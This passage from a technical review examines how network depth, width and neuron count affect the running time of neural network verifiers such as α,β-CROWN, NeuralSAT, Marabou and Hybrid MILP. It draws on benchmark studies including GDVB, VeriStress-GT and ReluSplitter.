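In the first experiment, every network had four layers of equal width, with 4, 16 or 64 neurons per layer (16, 64 or 256 in total). In the second, every network had 256 neurons, arranged in one layer of 256, two of 128 or four of 64. Xu and colleagues trained each network ten times and used 100 robustness properties, which is much better than using one network and one property per setting.

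Running time rose in both experiments. Xu and colleagues plot the times on logarithmic scales that extend to 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, for networks with at most 256 hidden neurons. They conclude only that verification time "can increase" with the number of neurons and with the number of layers.

The second result matters more for the rule about depth, since the extra time can't come from extra ReLUs. It can't come from extra weights either. Assuming the usual 784 pixels and ten outputs, the three shapes compare as follows:

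| Depth × width | Hidden neurons | Weights | Neurons in the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1×256 | 256 | 203,264 | 256 |
| 2×128 | 256 | 118,016 | 128 |
| 4×64 | 256 | 63,104 | 64 |

The deepest network has less than a third as many weights as the shallowest, because most of the weights connect pixels to the first layer. If verification time depended only on the number of weights, the deepest network should have been the quickest to verify.

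The last column suggests why it wasn't. The input to a first-layer neuron is a weighted sum of pixels that vary independently, so even interval bounds give its exact range. In the one-layer network, every intermediate bound is therefore exact, and no neuron is wrongly treated as unstable. In the four-layer network, this holds for a quarter of the neurons, and the bounds of the rest can carry errors that compound from layer to layer. This explanation fits Xu and colleagues' result, but they did not test it by measuring bounds or counting unstable neurons.

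### How far "can increase" goes

Xu and colleagues describe their study as opportunistic. They searched for a problem on which changing a feature would change some verifier's performance, and did not try to rank the features or describe how they interact. The study shows that depth can affect a verifier's performance at a fixed neuron count, but not how often it does. Because they were looking for cases with an effect, the effect they plotted may be larger than a typical one.

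One would also expect depth to slow Planet down, because it doesn't rebuild its relaxation after each split. A verifier that tightens its intermediate bounds during the search could therefore show a smaller difference between one layer and four.

Other trials in the same study show how much such findings depend on the verifier. Enlarging the permitted region slowed Reluplex but had no effect on Neurify, another verifier of the period. Increasing the number of inputs raised the share of properties that one of the branch-and-bound methods could settle, whereas in PCAMNIST more inputs made problems harder. The two studies used different properties, and more pixels may have made the classifiers easier to prove robust, but the disagreement is still a reason not to assume that any of these trends holds in general.

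The choice of training run mattered too. When Xu and colleagues trained one architecture ten times from different starting weights, the number of properties Planet settled varied between the copies. That is the reason for repeating the training in the layer trial, and it makes the depth result there more credible than anything one could extract from PCAMNIST. (A separate trial swapped a fully connected layer for a convolutional one and used an inexact method.)

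### Covering every pair of settings

GDVB starts from a seed, one network and one property that are already difficult, and produces variations on it. The user chooses which features to vary and a few levels for each. Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical. A version with seven features, five with five levels and two with six, has 5⁵ × 6² = 112,500 combinations before GDVB excludes the impossible ones, such as a network with no layers.

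GDVB requires only that every pair of levels from two different features occur together at least once. Software testers call such a list a covering array. Xu and colleagues give a small example based on DAVE-2, a network that computes a steering angle from a camera image. It has five convolutional layers, four fully connected hidden layers and 82,668 hidden neurons. With three features at two levels each, there are eight combinations, and four are enough to cover the pairs:

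| Neurons | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |

Any two columns contain all four pairs of percentages. The design includes the total number of neurons as a separate feature. The second network loses layers of both types but keeps the full number of neurons, so its remaining layers have to grow. GDVB produces the third network by removing two fully connected layers at random and then shrinking the remaining layers until the network has about 41,000 neurons.

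GDVB then trains each new network to imitate the outputs of the seed network. This technique, called distillation, keeps the new network's accuracy close to the original's. GDVB repeats the training with several random seeds.

Covering pairs is good for finding where a verifier fails but poor for measuring the effect of one feature, because any two rows of the table differ in two columns. Averaging doesn't fully solve the problem. The two networks that keep all their convolutional layers are also the two in which the neuron and fully connected levels match, so if those features interact, the interaction will appear in the average as an effect of the convolutional layers. Separating the interaction from the convolutional layers' own effect would take all eight combinations, or a trial like the one with 256 neurons.

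### Layers and neurons in the generated problems

Xu and colleagues generated two full benchmarks in 2020. One had 44 problems derived from DAVE-2, and the other had 30 derived from MNISTConvBig, a digit classifier with four convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 48,074 neurons. They trained five versions of each network and ran nine verifiers or variants with a limit of four hours per problem. The table lists the average number of problems that some of these verifiers solved. ERAN with DeepPoly is inexact, so it may return no answer however long it runs.

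| Verifier | MNISTConvBig (of 30) | DAVE-2 (of 44) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurify | 22.0 | 19.2 |
| ERAN with DeepPoly | 21.0 | 18.4 |
| Planet | 7.0 | 3.4 |
| Reluplex | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| BaB (input splitting) | 0.2 | 0 |

BaBSB, the best branch-and-bound method on the ACAS Xu networks, solved none of the problems here. It splits the input domain, which works for the five inputs of ACAS Xu but fails when there are thousands.

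Xu and colleagues plotted the largest and median levels of each feature among the problems each verifier solved, to see that feature's influence. On DAVE-2, Reluplex could handle several fully connected layers but had difficulty with large numbers of neurons and with convolutional layers. It appeared better than Planet on small, fully connected networks but worse on networks with convolutional layers or more neurons. The pattern for MNISTConvBig was similar.

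Reluplex's results are only weak evidence against the rule that deeper networks take longer to verify. DAVE-2's four fully connected layers contain only 1,324 of its 82,668 neurons. The plots also show which problems a verifier finished within four hours but not how long each took, so Reluplex could have been much slower on the deeper networks and still produced the same plot.

Two variants of ERAN provide some evidence in the other direction. Both add a refinement step to ERAN's basic methods, and both handled larger numbers of layers less well than the basic versions did. Bunel and colleagues describe the bounds from one variant, RefinePoly, as potentially tighter but needing more computation. The extra computation probably used up the time limit on deep networks before the tighter bounds could help, though Xu and colleagues only suggest generating more problems to investigate this.

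They also warn that many verifiers tend to score similarly on networks with fewer than 1,000 neurons, even when their scores would differ on larger networks. Every PCAMNIST network and every network in the trials with Planet is below that size.

### Newer verifiers on GDVB problems

Researchers have since used GDVB as a source of difficult problems for testing new search methods. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) used it in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* to evaluate NeuralSAT, an exact verifier that borrows a technique from logical solvers. When NeuralSAT finds that a combination of ReLU phases is impossible, it records the conflict and never tries that combination again. It can also restart the search in a different order while keeping the conflicts it has recorded.

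Their seed was a CIFAR-10 classifier with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. GDVB produced 42 networks from it, with 9,000 to 49,000 neurons each. They discarded problems that α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB (the verifier of Ferrari and colleagues) could solve within 20 seconds, leaving 60 problems. Restarts raised the number NeuralSAT solved from 38 to 58.

In *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) extended NeuralSAT into a verifier called VeriStable. They started from a digit classifier with three layers of 1,024 neurons and generated 38 networks with about 700 to 5,100 neurons. Combining these with 16 robustness properties gave 608 problems. They used a stricter filter than in the earlier experiment, removing every problem that α,β-CROWN or MN-BaB solved within 200 seconds. Of the 90 problems that remained, 51 were solved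 by at least one verifier.

| Verifier | CIFAR-10 problems (of 60, 1,800 s limit) | Digit problems (of 51, 900 s limit) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 60 | 40 |
| VeriStable | not tested | 48 |
| NeuralSAT (original) | 58 | 4 |
| MN-BaB | 47 | 20 |

The 518 problems that the filter removed are at least as informative as the 51 in the table. By 2024, 85% of the problems generated from a network with 3,072 neurons took no more than 200 seconds, while the 2020 plots for Planet used a scale reaching 10,000 seconds for 256 neurons. The comparison is rough because the later tests checked different properties and ran on a 64-core machine with a powerful graphics card. Even so, Planet's times are not a reliable guide to how long a network of a given shape takes to verify today.

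The filter also favours VeriStable in the ranking, since it removes the problems that were easiest for its two main rivals. α,β-CROWN did badly on the digit problems with its default settings, so Duong and colleagues used the settings its developers had chosen for a different set of digit networks.

Most of VeriStable's advantage came from combining two additions. Exploring many subproblems in parallel raised the number solved from 4 to 14. The other addition solves linear programs during the search to tighten the ranges of undecided neurons, some of which turn out to be stable once the verifier has fixed the phases of others. Alone, it raised the number solved only from 4 to 6, but with parallel search the number reached 38, and restarts brought it to 48.

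Neither paper tests whether tightening ranges during the search helps deep networks more than wide ones, because both report totals for each benchmark and don't separate the results by number of layers. The original NeuralSAT solved nearly all of the problems on the CIFAR-10 networks and very few on the digit networks, even though the CIFAR-10 networks have roughly ten times as many neurons. The stricter filter accounts for some of this difference, but neuron count alone is not enough to predict difficulty.

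Both leading tools have changed since those tests. NeuralSAT's entry in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) included stability detection, parallel search and restarts, the three additions that distinguished VeriStable. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) names NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN as the top two tools in the 2025 competition. NeuralSAT entered again in 2026, and its description in the report by Ladner and colleagues still emphasizes that it needs no tuning for individual benchmarks.

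*Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025) criticizes the amount of computation needed to generate problems by retraining or distilling networks. It also observes that many existing benchmarks have become trivial, while the harder ones often remain unsolvable. Its method takes an existing network and property, finds stable neurons, and makes them unstable. On a set of fully connected digit classifiers, this slowed verifiers by a factor of more than five on average.

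## Networks that grow while the correct answer stays known

Retraining a network at a new size changes the function it computes. If the larger network takes longer to verify, the cause may be its size, or its outputs may come closer to violating the property being verified. For many of the hardest problems, nobody knows the correct answer, so if one verifier reports a proof that no other tool can reproduce, it may be hard to tell whether that verifier has a bug. Constructing the network by hand so that the correct answer can be proved at each size avoids both problems.

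Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, use a program called VeriStress-GT to build networks of different sizes for which the correct answer is known. Each of its nine recipes takes settings such as depth or width and produces a network, an input and a radius at which the network is robust. (*SoundnessBench* (2024) covers the opposite case, networks with hidden counterexamples.) They generated 225 problems and gave five verifiers 600 seconds on each. Besides α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, they tested Marabou, which comes from several of the people behind Reluplex, and PyRAT and nnenum, which push sets of possible values through the network. All five ran on a 32-core processor, which put α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT at a disadvantage because they normally use a graphics card.

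### Fifty layers behind a single point

One recipe makes the network constant over the whole permitted region. Suppose an input value x has centre 0.5 and radius 0.1, so it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Choose two limits outside that range, say 0.3 and 0.7, and compute

g(x) = 2 + max(0.3 − x, 0) + max(x − 0.7, 0).

The first ReLU is active only when x is below 0.3 and the second only when x is above 0.7. Both output zero throughout the region, so g(x) = 2 there, although g changes further out (g(0.9) = 2.2). Applying the same construction to each input value maps the whole region to one point. A network of any depth or width can follow, and because its input is the same throughout the region, running it once shows whether it predicts the correct class for the whole region.

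Troxell and colleagues varied the depth of the network that follows, using 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 layers. Four verifiers proved all five problems, averaging 3.6 to 5.6 seconds per problem. nnenum doesn't support the layout. The slowest of the four took about 28 seconds in total, so it can't have spent longer than that on any one network.

Interval bounds explain why depth didn't matter. In the example, the input to each ReLU lies between −0.3 and −0.1, so both neurons are stable and the computed range of g is exactly [2, 2]. Every later interval then has zero width, so errors can't multiply from layer to layer and no later neuron is unstable. The verifier does more arithmetic for the extra layers but has no extra cases to search.

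### Layers that shrink the perturbation

In the deep contractive convolutional network, values can vary, but each layer reduces the variation. A layer multiplies the largest change in any value by at most the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one neuron. The recipe scales the weights so that this sum is at most λ < 1, and a ReLU never enlarges a difference. A perturbation of size ε is therefore at most λᴰε after D layers. With λ = 0.9, at most 81% of it is left after two layers and 35% after ten.

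The score of the correct class is a constant Γ plus a weighted sum of how far the last layer's values have moved from their values at the original image. All other classes score zero. If the absolute values of those final weights add up to s, the correct score can fall by at most s·λᴰε, so the network is robust whenever Γ is larger than that. (An optional first stage may enlarge the perturbation by a known factor, which multiplies the limit.)

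The 50 test networks had 2 to 10 of these layers, 4 to 64 channels per layer and λ between 0.70 and 0.98. The recipe also set the constants to make many neurons unstable, with target fractions from 10% to 70%. All five verifiers proved every problem, but their average times ranged from 2.0 seconds for nnenum to 232.4 seconds for NeuralSAT. These averages pool all the depths and widths, so they don't show how running time changes with either.

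In principle, one interval pass can solve each of these problems without a search, no matter how many neurons are unstable, because interval bounds multiply the radius by the same sums of absolute weights that the proof uses. NeuralSAT must therefore have spent its four minutes on work that the problem didn't require, such as computing tighter bounds than necessary. Troxell and colleagues don't break the time down.

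### Small networks that verifiers could not finish

Four other recipes produced much harder problems from ReLU networks. The table shows how many each verifier proved, with its average time in seconds in parentheses. Timeouts count as 600 seconds, and a dash means the verifier doesn't support the network.

| Recipe | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
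| Constant on the region | 5 | 5 (3.6) | 5 (5.6) | 5 (5.3) | 5 (3.9) | – |
| Contractive layers | 50 | 50 (61.0) | 50 (8.3) | 50 (232.4) | 50 (4.1) | 50 (2.0) |
| Opposed pairs | 14 | 13 (69.5) | 2 (507.7) | 6 (510.3) | 14 (21.1) | – |
| Shared filters | 46 | 36 (176.9) | 34 (167.5) | 35 (236.4) | 36 (133.9) | 31 (204.0) |
| Input corners | 22 | 19 (169.9) | 12 (274.0) | 19 (160.8) | 19 (93.6) | – |
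| Exact radius | 31 | 19 (242.4) | 19 (228.9) | 27 (126.9) | 19 (98.9) | 24 (136.1) |

In an opposed pair, the inputs to two neurons always add up to a positive constant, 2γ, so at least one input is always γ or more. The correct class's score is calculated by taking the larger output from each pair and then the smallest of those values, and therefore never drops below γ. But either neuron can be inactive, so a relaxation that treats the two separately allows both to output zero at once.

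The same idea applies to a convolutional network with shared filters. Two channels compute the same value s, add different constants b and c, and apply a ReLU. Because b > c, the difference max(s + b, 0) − max(s + c, 0) can't be negative. But if s lies between −1 and 1, with b = 0.1 and c = −0.1, separate interval bounds give the difference a lower bound of −0.9. One to four convolutional layers come before the pair, and any looseness they add to the range of s makes this error larger.

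The input-corner networks have a single layer of 16 to 4,096 ReLUs. Each wrong class's score is a sum of ReLUs with positive weights, so it is convex and peaks at a corner of the input region. The recipe evaluates the corners and uses the highest value to set the correct class's lead. Interval bounds add up the maximum of every ReLU, even though different ReLUs peak at different corners, so width alone can make the final bound very loose.

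For the exact-radius problems, Troxell and colleagues used mixed-integer programming to find the largest radius at which each small network is robust. They then tested the verifiers at radii between half that value and just below it. The networks had two hidden layers of 5 to 100 neurons. α,β-CROWN failed on 12 of the 31 problems, although it had needed at most 18 seconds for a network with 50 layers.

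Their only sweep that changes one setting at a time and reports a time for each value uses networks with one hidden layer that raises its inputs to a power instead of applying ReLUs. Increasing the width from 50 to 500 neurons left α,β-CROWN's average between 6 and 8 seconds. Raising the power had no effect up to 16, but at 22 three of five problems reached the 300-second limit. Moving the region closer to the decision boundary was worse still, with four timeouts out of five at the smallest gap. (The answers for these networks are less certain than the others, since they rest on a numerical search from 50 random starting points rather than a proof.)

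### Loose bounds or a long search

To find out why a verifier runs out of time, Troxell and colleagues compute a Difficulty Profile, a set of five measurements that don't depend on any particular verifier. One is M, the smallest lead of the correct class that they find by sampling the region. With L as the lower limit that interval bounds give for that lead, the measure of bound looseness is

G = (M − L) / |M|,

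apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If M is positive, G below 1 means that interval bounds already prove the property. A G of 1,000 means that the bounds lose about a thousand times the lead they are supposed to protect.

The other three measurements mostly concern the search. U is the fraction of neurons that are unstable under interval bounds. A is the logarithm of the number of different slopes, after rounding, that the network has at the sampled points, so A = 0 means the rounded slopes were the same at every sampled point. The last, effective gradient dimension, estimates how many inputs the lead depends on. It is the average of the ratio (sum of absolute slopes)² / (sum of squared slopes), which is 1 if only one input matters and r if r inputs matter equally.

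The input-corner problems most clearly separate the effect of loose bounds from that of search. They had A = 0 and an effective dimension near zero, yet verifiers slowed down or timed out as G grew. Loose bounds therefore probably caused the three failures that α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT each had, and most of Marabou's ten. The two effects are harder to tell apart in opposed pairs, which scored high on G, U and effective dimension. Marabou and NeuralSAT had the most trouble with these pairs, and both rely on a logical search whose running time depends on how many combinations of phases they must rule out. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that search caused the difficulty.

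Most of PyRAT's 12 failures on the exact-radius problems must have been runs that ended early without an answer. Its average time was 98.9 seconds, and 12 timeouts would have raised that to at least 232 seconds.

Across all the problems, a high fraction of unstable neurons had little effect on the rate of timeouts when the effective dimension was low. Troxell and colleagues rejected the number of layers as a measurement, arguing that depth causes difficulty only through effects the profile already captures. They also rejected the number of parameters because it doesn't distinguish easy large networks from hard small ones.

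### False counterexamples

Some failures were false counterexamples. Marabou reported them for five of the robust networks, NeuralSAT for two and nnenum for one, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT reported none. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. At 99.9% of the exact radius, the true lead is so small that a rounding error can make it look like a violation.

They also found a more serious bug by testing networks that were not robust. One verifier, which they don't name, had to check several ways a property could fail, but one of its routines returned only the result for the last one. The verifier could therefore report a proof even when an earlier case had a counterexample. The developers have since fixed the bug.

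The competition organizers tightened their rules for this reason. Ladner and colleagues explain that in 2026 a counterexample had to lie exactly inside the permitted region. If its output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the counterexample couldn't overturn another tool's proof.

### One neuron replaced by three

VeriStress-GT builds whole networks. ReluSplitter, which Li and Nguyen present in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, starts from a trained network and changes only how it computes its function. Suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 3 and 7, so that it is always active. ReluSplitter picks a number inside that range, such as 4.5, and replaces the neuron with

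a = max(z − 4.5, 0),  b = max(4.5 − z, 0),  m = max(a − b + 4.5, 0).

If z is above 4.5, then b = 0, and if z is below 4.5, then a = 0. In both cases a − b = z − 4.5, so m = max(z, 0), the same output as the original neuron. But the input to a ranges from −1.5 to 2.5, and the input to b from −2.5 to 1.5, so two unstable neurons have replaced a stable one. In a convolutional layer, ReluSplitter replaces a whole filter and chooses the number that destabilizes the most positions.

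Interval bounds lose no precision here, since they still put m between 3 and 7, but the triangle relaxation does. At z = 4.5, where a and b are both zero, it allows each of them any value up to 0.94, so m could be anything from about 3.56 to 5.44 instead of exactly 4.5. That slack carries over to later layers.

The replacement also makes the network larger. Splitting neurons in a layer adds one more layer, however many are split, and the unsplit neurons are copied forward through it. Li and Nguyen therefore built a control version with the same added layer and the same number of neurons, but no new instability. They split neurons only in the first hidden layer and used only problems that the verifiers could originally solve quickly. The table shows their results for 41 properties of fully connected digit classifiers, with times as multiples of the original time.

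| Verifier | Control, mean | Split, mean | Split, median | Split, timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1.07 | 12.6 | 1.10 | 3 |
| Marabou | 0.77 | 6.6 | 1.72 | 13 |
| NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 6.4 | 1.29 | 0 |
| nnenum | 1.58 | 7.5 | 4.73 | 1 |

The means are much higher than the medians because many problems were so easy that start-up dominated the time, while a few became far slower (up to 150 times for α,β-CROWN). Timeouts also hide part of the slowdown. On the small ACAS Xu networks the effect was weaker, and α,β-CROWN didn't slow down at all. On the Oval21 convolutional networks, α,β-CROWN took 3.0 times as long on average to verify the split versions and NeuralSAT took 9.8 times as long, compared with about 1.1 times for the controls. When Li and Nguyen reran 55 convolutional and residual problems that had timed out, only seven finished within the new 20-minute limit. The 2025 and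 2026 competitions both included ReluSplitter problems (Kaulen et al.; Ladner et al.).

The split network gives the same output as the original for every input, so the extra time comes from the verifier's method rather than from a harder function. The verifier relaxes a and b separately and may have to branch on both, although fixing the phase of one also fixes the phase of the other.

The control is more useful for judging the effect of depth. An extra layer added very little to the running time of most of these verifiers when it introduced no new unstable neurons. One exception was α,β-CROWN, which timed out on some residual control networks even though it quickly solved both the original and split versions. But the control's extra layer only copies values or adds two parts of the same value back together, whereas a trained layer mixes all its inputs and usually introduces unstable neurons.

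Built weights differ from trained ones in other ways too. Training is very unlikely to produce two neurons that are exact mirror images, and a verifier could detect and merge such pairs before starting. The contractive networks are even less typical because their interval ranges shrink at every layer, whereas Mao and colleagues found extremely loose interval bounds in the adversarially trained network they measured.

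## Fully connected digit classifiers from two to nine layers

Verifier developers have tested their tools on the same fully connected MNIST classifiers for years. One collection fixes the width at 256 neurons and varies the depth, while another varies both. The two collections show the effect of depth on running time reasonably clearly, but the way researchers chose the perturbation radii obscures the effect of width, so the two effects are hard to compare.

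### Two, four and six layers of 256

MNISTFC, a benchmark from the annual competition, has three networks with 2, 4 and 6 hidden layers of 256 neurons each, for totals of 512, 1,024 and 1,536 neurons. Each network comes with 30 robustness problems. Duong and colleagues ran six verifiers on all 90 problems in 2024, using a graphics card and a limit of 900 seconds. Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers in 2026, using only CPUs and a limit of 360 seconds.

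| Verifier | Solved in 2024 (of 90) | Solved in 2026 (of 90) | Mean time in 2026 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 78 | 41 | 224.8 |
| VeriStable | 78 | not tested | – |
| NeuralSAT | 59 | 35 | 266.8 |
| Marabou | 55 | 38 | 211.5 |
| nnenum | 52 | 37 | 209.1 |
| MN-BaB | 46 | not tested | – |
| PyRAT | not tested | 47 | 162.7 |

α,β-CROWN presumably solved fewer problems in 2026 because it had no graphics card and less than half the time. Eleven of the 90 problems had defeated every verifier by 2024, including those in the competitions.

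These totals combine the three depths, but the hardest problems may be on the deepest network. On the last 16 problems, Troxell and colleagues measured a bound looseness G of at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude above the rest of the set, and they suspect that this looseness is the main obstacle. If the list runs from the shallowest network to the deepest, all 16 belong to the six-layer network. In the formula for random weights, each hidden layer of 256 neurons makes interval ranges about 13 times too wide, so four extra layers would make them about 27,000 times looser, which is enough to explain the gap. But depth can't be the only cause, or all 30 problems on the deepest network would be extreme. G also rises when the radius is larger or the correct class has a smaller lead.

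Even separate totals for each network wouldn't isolate the effect of depth, because the deepest network has three times as many neurons as the shallowest. The PCAMNIST depth sweep has the same flaw.

### Three more layers at the same radius

The other collection comes from the public repository of the ERAN verifier and labels each network by its layers and width, so 5×100 has five hidden layers of 100 neurons. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) ran three branch-and-bound verifiers on 5×100 and 8×100. For both networks, they used a radius of 0.026, a time limit of 600 seconds, and those of the first 1,000 test images that the network classified correctly.

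| Verifier | Unsolved, 5×100 (of 960) | Unsolved, 8×100 (of 947) | GPU hours, 5×100 | GPU hours, 8×100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 92 (9.6%) | 180 (19.0%) | 31.4 | 41.3 |
| VeriNet | 380 (39.6%) | 446 (47.1%) | 66.7 | 76.6 |
| Oval | 530 (55.2%) | 560 (59.1%) | 90.8 | 94.7 |

All three verifiers left a larger share of images unsolved on the deeper network. The share roughly doubled for α,β-CROWN and rose only slightly for Oval.

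The extra hours come from timeouts. If every unsolved image used its full 600 seconds, timeouts took up about 15 of α,β-CROWN's 31 hours on 5×100 and 30 of its 41 hours on 8×100. The images it solved took about 67 seconds each on 5×100 and 53 on 8×100. More of the slow images probably timed out on 8×100 and so dropped out of this average, so the lower figure doesn't show that depth made any image easier.

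The deeper network also has 60% more neurons, so the comparison measures depth and size together. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) argues against holding size fixed. In its experiments on small controllers, solving time grew exponentially with both the number of layers and their width. It still recommends deeper networks, on the grounds that they need fewer neurons to represent the same function and so are quicker to verify. The digit classifiers show no such benefit, since 8×100 classified 13 fewer images correctly than 5×100.

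### Where the radii prevent an answer

In *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025), Liao, Genest and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN on five networks from this collection, using the first 100 test images. An image is undecided if the verifier neither proves robustness nor finds a counterexample. The last column counts the correctly classified images for which no attack found a counterexample.

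| Network | Neurons | Radius | Undecided after 10 s | Undecided after 2,000 s | Possibly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×100 | 500 | 0.026 | 57 | 50 | 90 |
| 8×100 | 800 | 0.026 | 63 | 58 | 86 |
| 5×200 | 1,000 | 0.015 | 50 | 46 | 96 |
| 8×200 | 1,600 | 0.015 | 56 | 54 | 91 |
| 6×500 | 3,000 | 0.035 | 53 | 50 | 94 |

At both widths, eight more images are undecided with eight layers than with five. The undecided share of the possibly robust images rises from 56% to 67% at width 100 and from 48% to 59% at width 200. Eight images is a small difference, and there is only one trained network of each shape, but the larger sample of Kaulen and colleagues shows the same trend at width 100.

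The networks with twice the width have four fewer undecided images at either depth, but they were tested at a radius of 0.015 instead of 0.026, which makes the problems easier. The table therefore can't show whether adding three layers makes verification harder than doubling the width does.

The 5×200 and 8×100 networks are the closest in neuron count. The deeper network leaves 12 more images undecided despite having 200 fewer neurons, as the rule about depth would predict. However, its radius is 73% larger, which could explain the difference even if depth had no effect.

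Giving every network the same radius might not be enough either. The 6×500 network has the largest radius in the table and six times as many neurons as 5×100, yet the same number of undecided images. Attacks also succeeded on fewer of its correctly classified images (6, against 9 for 5×100). It is probably more robust, so a radius at which 5×100 is hard to verify could be easy for 6×500.

Running times don't help, because they mostly count timeouts. On 5×100, 50 timeouts at 2,000 seconds contribute 1,000 seconds to the average over 100 images, and the reported average is 1,026. (For 8×100, the paper prints an average of 930 seconds in one table and 1,163 in another. Only the higher figure is consistent with 58 timeouts.)

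Raising the time limit from 10 to 2,000 seconds settled between two and seven more images per network, so more time wouldn't have changed much. Liao and colleagues also gave three other exact methods up to 10,000 seconds per image on the 5×100 network. Marabou proved 28 images robust, full mixed-integer programming 40 and nnenum 49, compared with 40 for α,β-CROWN with a 2,000-second limit. nnenum averaged almost 5,000 seconds per image.

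### Exact solving for a few chosen neurons

On 5×100 at the same radius, α,β-CROWN left half the images undecided in Liao and colleagues' tests but fewer than 10% in Kaulen and colleagues' tests. Kaulen and colleagues let α,β-CROWN spend up to 240 seconds tightening bounds with a mixed-integer solver before branching, which is probably the main reason for the difference. Liao and colleagues also list results for a version with this kind of refinement, which left 13 of 100 images undecided on 5×100 and 21 on 8×100, close to what Kaulen and colleagues found.

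Liao and colleagues give binary variables to only a few unstable neurons and use the triangle relaxation for the rest, an approach called partial MILP (mixed-integer linear programming). The verifier works through the network one layer at a time. For each neuron, it solves one partial MILP to find the lowest possible input and another to find the highest, then uses that range when it computes the next layer. With K binary variables, each partial MILP requires solving at most 2ᴷ linear programs, however many neurons the network has.

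The method depends on choosing the right neurons to encode exactly. To find an upper limit for a target neuron, the verifier first solves one linear program with every ReLU relaxed and checks where the solution differs from the real network. Suppose an earlier neuron has the input range [−1, 1] and feeds the target with weight 2. In the solution, its input is 0 and its output is 0.5, the highest value the triangle relaxation allows at that input, but the true output is 0. Encoding this neuron exactly could lower the target's limit by as much as 2 × 0.5 = 1, so its score is 1. If the weight were −2, maximizing the target would already bring the output down to its true value of 0, and the score would be 0. Liao and colleagues prove that the score never underestimates the improvement from encoding that one neuron exactly.

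Bounding a neuron takes longer in later layers, because the problem includes every layer before it. Liao and colleagues therefore encode fewer neurons exactly when bounding later hidden layers, so that each hidden layer takes about the same time. They encode at least 48 neurons exactly for the second hidden layer, 21 for the third, 11, 6, 3 and 2 for the fourth to seventh, and one for the eighth. They encode at least 14 for the output layer. The first hidden layer needs none, since its interval bounds are exact.

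The full verifier, Hybrid MILP, first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 seconds (30 seconds for the 6×500 network), then applies partial MILP to the images still undecided. The table shows the number of undecided images out of 100, with the average time per image in seconds in parentheses.

| Network | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Refined version | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×100 | 50 (1,026) | 13 (92) | 13 (46) |
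| 8×100 | 58 (1,163) | 21 (102) | 15 (61) |
| 5×200 | 46 (930) | 9 (80) | 8 (71) |
| 8×200 | 54 (1,083) | 16 (83) | 8 (78) |
| 6×500 | 50 (1,002) | not reported | 10 (402) |

Going from five to eight layers adds only two undecided images at width 100 and none at width 200 with Hybrid MILP, compared with eight and seven with the refined version. Liao and colleagues explain that the refined version can run full mixed-integer programming on almost all neurons of the five-layer networks, but only on a fraction of those in the eight-layer ones. Much of the extra difficulty of the deeper networks therefore seems to come from loose bounds that a verifier can tighten if it uses its running time efficiently.

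A smaller test on 5×100 supports this. Liao and colleagues computed ranges for the third hidden layer twice, once using second-layer ranges from linear programming and once using second-layer ranges from partial MILP. The partial MILP ranges were more accurate and made the third-layer ranges much tighter.

Hybrid MILP isn't an exact verifier, because it leaves an image undecided when partial MILP can't settle it. Its running times are therefore a better measure of how long it takes to compute bounds than of how long a full search takes. Excluding the initial 10-second runs, images that reached partial MILP took roughly 69 seconds each on 5×100, 85 on 8×100, and just under 130 on both networks of width 200. Doubling the width added more time than adding three layers did, even though the smaller radius used for the wider networks should, if anything, have made them quicker. Starting from 5×100,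 doubling the width also adds more neurons than adding three layers does (500 instead of 300), and the method has to compute a range for each one.

### Predicting time from the architecture

Liao and colleagues call the number of activation functions a poor indicator of verification difficulty. α,β-CROWN left half the images undecided on the 5×100 network, which has 500 ReLUs, but none on a residual network with 107,496 ReLUs, where it took two seconds per image. The residual network was trained to be easy to verify and classified only 29 of the 100 images correctly, so this comparison is better evidence about the effect of training than about the effect of size.

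König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tests a much broader sample of 79 image classifiers on 100 images each. The sample includes the three MNISTFC networks and other digit classifiers labelled from 3×50 to 9×200. At a radius of 0.012 and with a limit of one hour per problem, α,β-CROWN solved 2,247 of 2,500 problems on MNIST networks with ReLUs and no max-pooling. König groups the results by dataset, activation function and layer type, so they don't show the effect of depth or width. Difficulty also depends on the verifier. MN-BaB solved fewer of the same problems (2,103), but these included 18 that neither of the other verifiers run on graphics cards solved.

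The study by Kaulen and colleagues, which König also co-authored, is mainly about predicting timeouts. Every ten seconds, their program predicts whether the verifier will finish within the 600-second limit, and it stops the run if it predicts a timeout with at least 99% confidence. For α,β-CROWN, this cut total running time by 30% on 5×100 without losing any answers. On 8×100, where there were more timeouts to avoid, it cut running time by 57% and lost one answer.

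They also tried to predict the running time itself from the first ten seconds. For α,β-CROWN, the rank correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.95 on 5×100 and 0.93 on 8×100 (a value of 1 means the order is exactly right). For Oval it was only 0.47 and 0.32.

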